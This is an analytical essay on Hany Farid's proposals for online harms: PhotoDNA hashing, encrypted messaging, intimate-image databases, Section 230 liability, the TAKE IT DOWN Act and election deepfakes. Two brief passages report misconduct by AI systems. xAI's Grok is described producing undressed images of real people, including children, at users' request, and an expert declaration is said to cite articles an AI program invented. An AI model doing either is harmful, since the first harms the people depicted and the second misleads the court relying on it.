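In 2003 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, asked technology companies to find a way to remove child sexual abuse images from their networks. Farid says in *Protecting Children Online* that they did nothing for five years. Microsoft invited him to one of the companies' meetings in 2008, and within about a year he and Microsoft researchers had built PhotoDNA. It converted each picture to black and white, divided it into squares and turned the shading of the squares into a hash. When a user uploads a picture, a service that uses PhotoDNA compares the picture's hash with those of known abuse images, and can block and report a match immediately.

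Companies can license PhotoDNA for free, and many have. Farid writes that it produced more than 95 percent of the 18.4 million reports that the main US reporting centre received in 2018. This figure shows how heavily companies rely on PhotoDNA, but it doesn't measure what share of all abuse images the tool finds, because PhotoDNA can't match new images that aren't in its database.

Farid puts PhotoDNA's expected error rate at about one in 50 billion. He contrasts this with an AI system Facebook presented in the same period, which could tell broccoli from marijuana with 91 percent accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair, since Facebook's system had to classify pictures it had never seen. Farid doesn't specify whether his rate applies to each upload or to each comparison with a database entry. At a billion uploads a day, a per-upload rate would mean one false match about every 50 days,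 while a per-comparison rate would mean about 20,000 a day if the database had a million entries. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, calls the errors of perceptual hashing in general "non-negligible" and adds that attackers can alter an image precisely enough to avoid a match or cause a false one.

### Scanning encrypted messages

PhotoDNA normally runs on a company's servers, so the company must be able to read the images. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender's and the recipient's devices can decrypt a message. When Facebook announced in 2019 that it would encrypt its messaging services this way, Farid objected that most reports to the US centre came from those services. He later wrote that full encryption would make PhotoDNA "impotent".

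Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a messaging app should be as private as a living room. She compared the US Justice Department's demand for access to putting a camera in every living room to catch "a few child predators". Farid replied that nobody has absolute privacy at home either, since police can enter with a warrant, and that the department wanted access only with a warrant. He also asked whether a few predators could account for 45 million reported images and videos in one year.

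His second point is strong, but the warrant argument doesn't justify matching. Police need grounds to suspect a particular person before they get a warrant, whereas PhotoDNA checks everyone's pictures. A better defence is that matching reveals very little, because the software detects only known images.

Farid says hashing can be adapted to work with encryption. A video transcript from Global Child Exploitation Policy describes two ways to do it. The sender's phone can check a picture before encrypting it, or a sealed part of the server can decrypt the picture, compute its hash and encrypt it again without any employee seeing it. Apple announced a version of the phone check in 2021, paused it within weeks after a privacy backlash, and cancelled it in 2022. Researchers had meanwhile shown that tiny changes to a picture could fool Apple's hash.

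Critics also fear that a system built for child abuse images will spread to other material. Farid finds this hard to take seriously, because offline societies restrict some speech without adopting general censorship. But matching did spread to terrorist content, a use that Farid proposed in 2016 and large platforms agreed to that December. Many people will think this extension was right, but it shows that a company can change what the software looks for by changing the database. Ofcom notes that outsiders may find such databases hard to inspect.

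### A shared database for intimate images

In his 2024 Senate testimony, Farid proposed the same approach for nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). Social media companies would share a global database of identified images, so that a picture removed from one platform could not reappear on another. He cited a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 percent said they had been victims. He considers that figure a minimum because many victims may not know they are victims.

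He was less hopeful in his later interview with Scientific American. He said matching works fairly well against child abuse images of real children, because the same files keep circulating, but can't keep up with AI-generated NCII. A new fake of the same woman in a different pose has light and dark areas in different places, so its hash won't match the earlier fake's, and somebody has to find and report it separately.

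In the interview, Farid expects less of the database, but there is still a case for it. Farid (2021), in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, had already described the technique as a way to limit the redistribution of content, a narrower aim than catching new images. If a man posts one picture of his former partner on ten sites, a single entry in a shared database can stop him, or anyone who saved a copy, from uploading it to those sites again. This is most useful for real photographs and recordings, because an abuser can't generate more of those.

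A service called StopNCII already does part of this. A victim's own device computes the hash, and participating platforms receive only that hash, so she never has to send the picture to anyone. The service can't protect her on sites that don't take part, or from an image she hasn't yet discovered.

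## Liability, and the laws on sexual and election deepfakes

Unless a law requires it, companies decide for themselves whether to match images or display provenance records. Farid thinks they would do much more to prevent harm if victims could sue them. He told Scientific American that a company should pay for the harm its product does if the company "knew or should have known" the harm would happen, as makers of physical products already do.

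In the United States the main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law under which online platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. One part stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Another protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress passed the law after two court rulings that together meant a company could become legally responsible for its users' posts if it checked them, but not if it ignored them.

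Farid discussed the law at a House hearing in October 2019 and testified about disinformation at another in June 2020. He made his fullest argument in the Senate three years later.

### Hosting and design

In *Platform Accountability*, his written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in March 2023, Farid proposed that Section 230 should protect companies only for hosting what users post, and no longer for how they design their products.

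Farid's model for liability is Lemmon v. Snap. In 2017 three Wisconsin teenagers died in a car crash while using a Snapchat filter to record their speed, which reached 123 miles per hour. Their parents sued, arguing that the app's trophies and streaks encouraged dangerous driving. A lower court ruled that Section 230 protected Snap. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the suit go ahead because the parents were objecting to Snap's own filter, which Snap could have changed without reading or deleting anyone's messages. Snap then removed the filter.

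Farid wanted courts to treat recommendations the same way. The Supreme Court was then considering Gonzalez v. Google, in which the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos. Google replied that nobody could use so much material unless algorithms sorted it. Farid said this argument confused search with recommendation. Someone who types a query wants relevant results, but someone who opens a link to one video hasn't asked YouTube to queue up another. He said recommendations account for 70 percent of the videos people watch on YouTube, and exist to keep viewers on the site so that they see advertisements. YouTube also argued that its algorithm was neutral because it treated cat videos and ISIS videos alike. Farid thought this was the defect, and that YouTube should withdraw the feature until the algorithm could tell the two apart.

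The line between search and recommendation is less clear than he suggests. Search also earns Google advertising money, and many people open TikTok because they want it to choose for them. The comparison with Lemmon has a more serious weakness, because Snap's filter was dangerous whatever anyone posted, while the harm alleged in Gonzalez depended on what the recommended videos showed. A court would therefore have had to consider content as well as design.

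### After Gonzalez

In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in a companion case, Twitter v. Taamneh, that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by hosting ISIS material and recommending it with the algorithms they used for everything else. It then sent Gonzalez back to the lower court without deciding what Section 230 covers. Farid's reform would therefore have done little for the Gonzalez family, because removing immunity lets a victim sue, but she still has to show that the company is liable under some other law.

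Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether platforms can be held liable for what they recommend. In August 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a choking "challenge" that the app recommended to her. The court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim against Facebook by the daughter of a pastor murdered in the Charleston church shooting, reasoning that arranging and recommending posts is part of publishing them. The TikTok ruling is close to what Farid wants, but it could also give platforms a new defence, because the First Amendment may protect recommendations if they are a company's own speech.

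Some companies have settled such claims. Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over claims that it knowingly hooked children on Facebook and Instagram (Davy, 2026, *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*). TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to add usage limits and age checks (Law360, *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*). These deals support Farid's view that the threat of liability changes what companies do, though we can't tell from them how a court would have ruled.

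### Who is responsible for AI output

Farid thinks Section 230 gives AI companies much less protection. If a company's chatbot persuades someone to harm themselves, he told the senators, "you don't have immunity. This is your content" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He was more cautious with Scientific American, telling it that the law "most likely" doesn't cover generative AI.

The law doesn't protect anyone who helped create the unlawful content. Jennifer Bennett, an appellate lawyer who testified beside Farid, gave the example of a housing website that requires landlords to choose which races they will rent to. The website isn't protected, because it contributed the illegal part of the resulting advertisement. A "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, seems to be in the same position, because the app adds the nudity. A chatbot that accurately quotes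 somebody else's defamatory web page would have a better defence.

Lawsuits against Elon Musk's company xAI may test this. Its chatbot Grok made images of real people, including children, in bikinis or undressed at users' request, and several people have sued, saying xAI should be liable. In July 2026 xAI sued one of the users, according to *csam*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026).

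### When a design rule becomes a speech rule

Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford who was a Google lawyer for ten years, defends Section 230. In *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), she told the Senate Commerce Committee in March that a law nominally about design can force platforms to change their rules for speech. For example, if YouTube had to pay whenever a recommended video contributed to violence, it would be safest to stop recommending anything about war or extremism, including good journalism. The First Amendment would prevent legislators from ordering that directly. Keller cited California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, parts of which the Ninth Circuit blocked because they made companies act as censors for the state.

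She also expects companies to remove too much, because honouring every complaint is cheaper than investigating it. Under Europe's "right to be forgotten", people have asked Google to remove 7.8 million web pages from its search results, and Google considers nearly half of those claims invalid. Google is rich enough to reject bad complaints, but smaller companies may not be. The video site Veoh won a copyright case but went bankrupt in the process. YouTube, which faced a similar case, survived more than $100 million in legal fees.

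Farid had responded to similar objections at the 2023 hearing. "Small platforms have small problems," he said, adding that small companies in Europe comply with stricter rules quite easily. He also said that opponents had wrongly predicted the destruction of the internet before. Veoh is a good counterexample to his first point, since its legal costs were far out of proportion to its size. On his second point, not destroying the internet is a low standard for a law. A 2018 law that removed Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking met that standard, but Senator Mazie Hirono noted at the same hearing that sex workers had legitimate concerns about its effect on their safety.

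The law professor Mary Anne Franks gave a better answer to the senators' question about over-removal. She said that platforms with immunity can already delete lawful posts by marginalised groups whenever they want, so the present law doesn't protect those speakers either.

Farid's distinction between hosting and design also answers part of Keller's objection. If YouTube turns off autoplay, nobody's video disappears. Keller considers autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications unsettled, and she asked Congress to wait for the courts. She and Farid therefore disagree little about features that work the same way whatever the content is, and much more about recommendations, which were his main example.

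### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Farid applies his ideas about liability most forcefully to sexual deepfakes. In his 2024 Senate testimony, he said that forgers used to need thousands of images of a person and now need one, so the threat has spread from film stars such as Scarlett Johansson to anyone with a photograph online. In a survey he cited, 1.8 percent of respondents admitted making nonconsensual intimate imagery, and 2.2 percent said they were victims of it. He also blamed academics, such as the Berkeley researchers who released an image-conversion program called pix2pix without foreseeing that somebody would use it to build DeepNude, an early nudify app.

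*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in August 2024, deepfakes affected thousands of people at more than 500 schools, and over 80 percent of the identified suspects were minors.

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act made publishing intimate images a crime in certain circumstances and required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platform requirements on 19 May 2026. Farid, who worked on early versions of the bill, told Scientific American that it was "a pretty good law when it started" and "a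 terrible law on the way out". He had three complaints.

His first objection is that 48 hours is far too long when a post finds most of its audience almost immediately. The victim waits even longer, because the 48 hours start only when the platform receives her request. She first has to discover the image, then send a signed notice giving its location and stating her good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, according to the National Law Review. A new fake of her requires another notice. The two-day limit is still useful, because images can otherwise stay online for years. A shorter limit would give platforms less time to check whether a request was honest.

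He also complains that the Act doesn't hold the makers of nudify apps accountable, and the enforcement record mostly supports him. In May 2026 the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools, with possible penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It objected that they had no process for victims to request removal (FTC, 2026), so a company could presumably add a removal form and keep selling the tool.

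An Ohio man named Strahler is believed to be the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty to publishing AI forgeries, among other crimes. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty cyberstalking exes creating AI generated obscene material*. The Act's criminal part covers publication, so it doesn't obviously apply to companies that only supplied such tools.

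Minnesota has gone further and made companies strictly liable for nudification, so a victim need not prove what the company knew or intended. xAI sued to block the law. Masnick and Moody (2026), in *nudification*, object that it counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even when the person in the picture consented. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, reports that a judge ruled against xAI in September, citing its delay of almost three months in suing, and that the Eighth Circuit was reviewing the law by November. Farid's standard, that the company knew or should have known, is less strict and might be easier to defend in court.

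Farid's third complaint, that the Act has no penalty for false reports, also seems right. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so the law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" material unless it is clearly lawful. Farid expects people to use the law as a weapon, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use it himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was. Penalties might deter some abuse, but probably not most of it. Keller points out that improper claims are still extremely common under US copyright law, which has both penalties and appeals.

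By September 2026 the FTC was asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that missed the deadline. It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by then.

### App stores, payment firms and hosts

Farid would rather pressure the companies that sexual deepfake businesses depend on. He names the Apple and Google app stores, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, and the "couple dozen companies" that host the material. A takedown notice removes only one image and its identical copies, but losing card payments may force a nudify service to close. In 2024 he said such pressure had worked when financial companies withheld service from Pornhub over child abuse material and from Backpage, a classified advertising site, over sex trafficking.

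The same power can easily suppress lawful material. When Visa and Mastercard cut off Pornhub in December 2020, the site removed every video from unverified uploaders, most of its library, whether or not the video was abusive. In July 2025 the games shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies raised concerns. The affected creators had no trial and often had nobody to appeal to.

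Farid's wording in 2024 increased this risk unnecessarily. He said financial companies should refuse services that primarily host or produce NCII "or other illegal and harmful content". The word "primarily" would exempt general-purpose sites, but "harmful" could cover much lawful speech. He acknowledged that asking cloud and network companies to do the same was "more fraught".

The government also can't freely apply this pressure itself. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit ruled that an Illinois sheriff had violated the First Amendment by pressing Visa and Mastercard to abandon Backpage, one of Farid's two success stories. Officials may not threaten Visa to suppress lawful speech, though Visa may choose its own customers. In *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media*, Farid (2025) calls for "reasonable and proportional interventions" that still allow creative uses of AI. A law against processing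 payments for services whose main product is NCII would meet that standard better than general pressure to drop anything harmful.

### Elections and the liar's dividend

Farid is more cautious about restricting political deepfakes. He reminded the senators in 2024 that it isn't illegal for a politician to lie and that most restrictions on political speech are legally difficult. He makes an exception for deception meant to interfere with elections.

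His clearest example, in The Cairo Review, is a phone call that an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received in January 2024. A voice that sounded like President Biden's told them not to vote in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the call, and a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Regulators punished both the call's organizer and its distributor under telephone rules unrelated to Section 230.

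In another of his examples, Trump claimed that a real photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. He was trying to benefit from the liar's dividend. Farid suggested that by denying her crowds Trump was preparing to claim fraud if he lost, but Trump won, so this was never tested.

Tesla's lawyers tried a similar argument in court after a man died in a crash and his family cited a 2016 recording in which Musk said that Teslas could already drive more safely than people. They responded that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, refused to let famous people use this argument to avoid responsibility for their recorded words.

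False claims of this kind are common in at least some settings. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was people calling real media fake. It is less clear how well such claims work. In survey experiments by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, politicians regained some support by dismissing a written report of a scandal as misinformation, but not when there was video.

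The evidence that deepfakes change votes is weak too. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour, and found only inconclusive evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive. Many of the experiments didn't compare a deepfake with the same lie in writing, so they couldn't show whether the deepfake had a greater effect. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided an election in 2024. The most-cited possible case of a deepfake deciding an election is a fake audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 vote.

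This doesn't contradict Farid, who concedes that the effect of deepfakes on the 2024 result is "difficult to quantify". A fake that moved a few thousand votes could matter in a close race, and its effect might still be impossible to detect afterwards. But his warnings about elections rest on what deepfakes might do, whereas the harm from sexual deepfakes and voice scams is already well documented.

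When Raza wrote, before the November 2026 midterms, campaigns had already begun using deepfakes openly. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted a labelled AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had really said, but only to a print reporter. It is hard to write a law against such a video because it could mislead viewers about his manner without inventing a quotation.

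### The California and Minnesota election laws

In 2024 Farid told the senators that California and Minnesota had passed laws against election deepfakes, and predicted that opponents would soon challenge them under the First Amendment. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Harris's voice, later sued both states on those grounds.

A legal challenge to California's election deepfake laws largely succeeded. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of a law against distributing deceptive election deepfakes, and in August 2025 he struck it down for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with Section 230. The reform of Section 230 that Farid proposed in 2023 would probably not have saved the second law, because it would still protect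 platforms that host users' posts, and the law penalised them for those posts.

Minnesota's law, passed in 2023 and amended in 2024, initially survived a challenge by Kohls and a state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and the legislator had waited too long to sue. She didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. She also threw out the declaration of one of the state's experts, a Stanford professor who studies deception, because it cited articles that an AI program had invented. Musk's company X filed its own challenge that April.
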